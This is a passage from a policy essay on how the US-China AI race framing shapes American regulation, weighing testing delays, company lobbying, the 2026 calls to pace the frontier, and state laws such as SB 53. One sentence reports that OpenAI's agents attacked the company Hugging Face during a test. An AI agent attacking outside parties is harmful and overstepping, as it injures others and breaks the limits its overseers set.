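A rough calculation shows how officials could weigh a rule's benefits against its effect on the American lead. Suppose a testing rule delays every American model by two weeks. If American companies are seven months ahead and capability doubles every four months, their best model is about 3.4 times as capable as the best Chinese one without the rule, and about 3.1 times with it. Officials could then ask whether the tests prevent enough harm to justify the difference. A rule that made American research 10% slower would have a larger effect,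 because it would shorten the lead by about 1.2 months every year.

These figures rest on the assumption that Chinese companies advance at the same speed whatever American companies do, which Arbel and Tokson dispute. OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, in September 2024. It kept its methods secret, but the release showed that the approach worked, and DeepSeek had a similar model four months later. Anthropic has also accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect its models' answers for training. If Chinese companies learn this much from American ones, a two-week delay in an American release may also delay the Chinese release that follows.

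The two professors acknowledge that chip machinery and stealth aircraft are counterexamples, because countries have kept leads in both for decades. Cost-benefit analysis is also hard when the possible outcomes include extinction and domination, since nobody knows their probabilities. But if officials had to estimate in writing how much a month of the lead was worth, others could at least dispute the number.

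### Could deregulation make the country less safe?

Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, goes further than Arbel and Tokson. He calls the policy of giving up rules for speed the "Regulation Sacrifice" and argues that it fails even if national security is all that matters. In his view, it makes sense only if three things are true:

1. The extra speed produces a lead that lasts.
2. Rules slow companies down enough to matter.
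3. Being first adds more to security than hurried, lightly supervised releases take away.

Against the first, he cites Chatbot Arena, a website that measures which models' answers people prefer. The best American model's lead over the best Chinese one shrank from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. But a model can write answers people like without being good at finding software flaws or doing AI research.

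His evidence on the second is the weakest. Much of it concerns environmental rules, which sometimes led companies to invent cleaner and cheaper products. He also cites a survey in which 43% of organisations thought that governing AI well would help them use more of it. That isn't evidence of how much a testing rule would delay OpenAI, because the survey covered managers' hopes about their own use of AI.

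He is most persuasive on the third. A company that hurries may leave its models easy to steal, and a rival that steals them gets the dangerous capability without paying to develop it. A rule that made companies guard their models better would protect both the public and the American lead. Another of his examples, screening orders for synthetic DNA so that nobody can buy the parts of a dangerous virus, would hardly slow AI research. So rules and speed conflict less often than the race framing implies, although they do conflict when a test holds up a release.

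Some of Abiri's details are unreliable. He writes that the weights of Meta's Llama 3 leaked within days, but the news report he cites is about the original LLaMA, in 2023. His argument also has a tension. If dangerous capabilities spread within months, American rules can only postpone them, because someone abroad will soon have them too. His answer is international oversight, which brings back the problem of checking what a rival is doing in its data centres.

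He finds a narrower version of the same bargain in China. In 2023 Beijing dropped a plan to license all generative AI services in advance, but kept its security reviews and political censorship. Scholars he cites connect the decision to drop the plan with the race. Each government can use the other's leniency to justify its own.

### Companies that want opposite things

If companies promote the race for profit, the policies they support should match their business interests, and on chips they do. Anthropic, which competes with Chinese laboratories that need the chips, wants tighter export controls. Nvidia, which would like to sell to those laboratories, calls the controls "misguided" and says America wins by "sharing our technologies with the world". Both companies talk about winning, so the race framing can support either policy. Since they disagree about the controls, the industry as a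 whole can't have dictated what Washington did about chips.

Particular companies may still have influenced particular presidents. Biden's policy was close to Anthropic's position, and Trump's has been closer to Nvidia's. Transformer points out that Trump's advisers came from Andreessen Horowitz, Scale AI and similar firms. But presidents also appoint people who already agree with them, so those connections can't show whether the firms shaped Trump's policy.

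Supporters of regulation have interests too. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI’s Preemption Request Highlights State Laws’ Downsides* (2025) describes a $227 million industry in AI governance that could suffer if Congress cancelled state laws.

The events of September 2026 are harder to explain by profit alone. On 3 September Altman said he wanted to avoid both "blind optimism" and "doomerism", according to Axios' *Sam Altman's sobering siren* (2026). Nine days later Anthropic's Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for independent evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and international cooperation. The news agency ANI reported that Altman agreed the frontier needed pacing and promised to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators.

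Companies that used the race only to escape restraint wouldn't have asked for this. Self-interest could still explain it, since a leader benefits if everyone slows down while it is ahead. OpenAI also had a reputation to repair, because its agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test in July. Altman told Axios that his concern came from the speed of progress rather than that incident. OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* that it had already paused some of its training for two weeks that summer, and giving up training time is better evidence of sincerity than an interview.

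Other companies kept pressing for speed. Jensen Huang of Nvidia told commerce and technology ministers at a G20 meeting that the worst outcome would be "that you are left behind", according to Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026). Trump's position didn't change either. Two days before Amodei's essay, he had said he worried about failing to "win AI". The race framing no longer depended on OpenAI and Anthropic, whatever companies had done to bring it to Washington.

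### Did the rules get weaker?

Federal AI rules did weaken. Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on the day DeepSeek released its R1 model. David Sacks later argued that R1 proved Trump right, because the order had "hamstrung" American companies without asking whether China would do the same. Trump had promised the repeal during his campaign, before R1 existed, so Sacks was using the race to defend a decision Trump had already made.

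Congress is a better test of whether the race framing weakens regulation. In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI. Arbel and Tokson describe how a trade group called the ban important to the race against China, and how advertisements warned, "we can’t let China get the upper hand". The Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1. The vote is a counterexample to a claim by Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, who told Transformer it was an open secret that in Washington you can "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done".

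The race framing hasn't stopped states from regulating the most advanced models. In September 2025, a year after his veto, Newsom signed another bill by Wiener, SB 53, which requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. New York's law, which Bores sponsored, takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois has also passed a law on frontier AI.

The race framing may have helped to soften the laws that state legislators passed. SB 53 mostly requires companies to disclose what they do, while SB 1047 would also have required them to be able to shut a model down and exposed them to lawsuits over catastrophic harm. But Wiener had many objections to answer when he wrote SB 53, and most had nothing to do with China. The state laws also remain vulnerable to the federal override that OpenAI requested in 2025, although OpenAI acknowledged in its submission that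 this would take an act of Congress.
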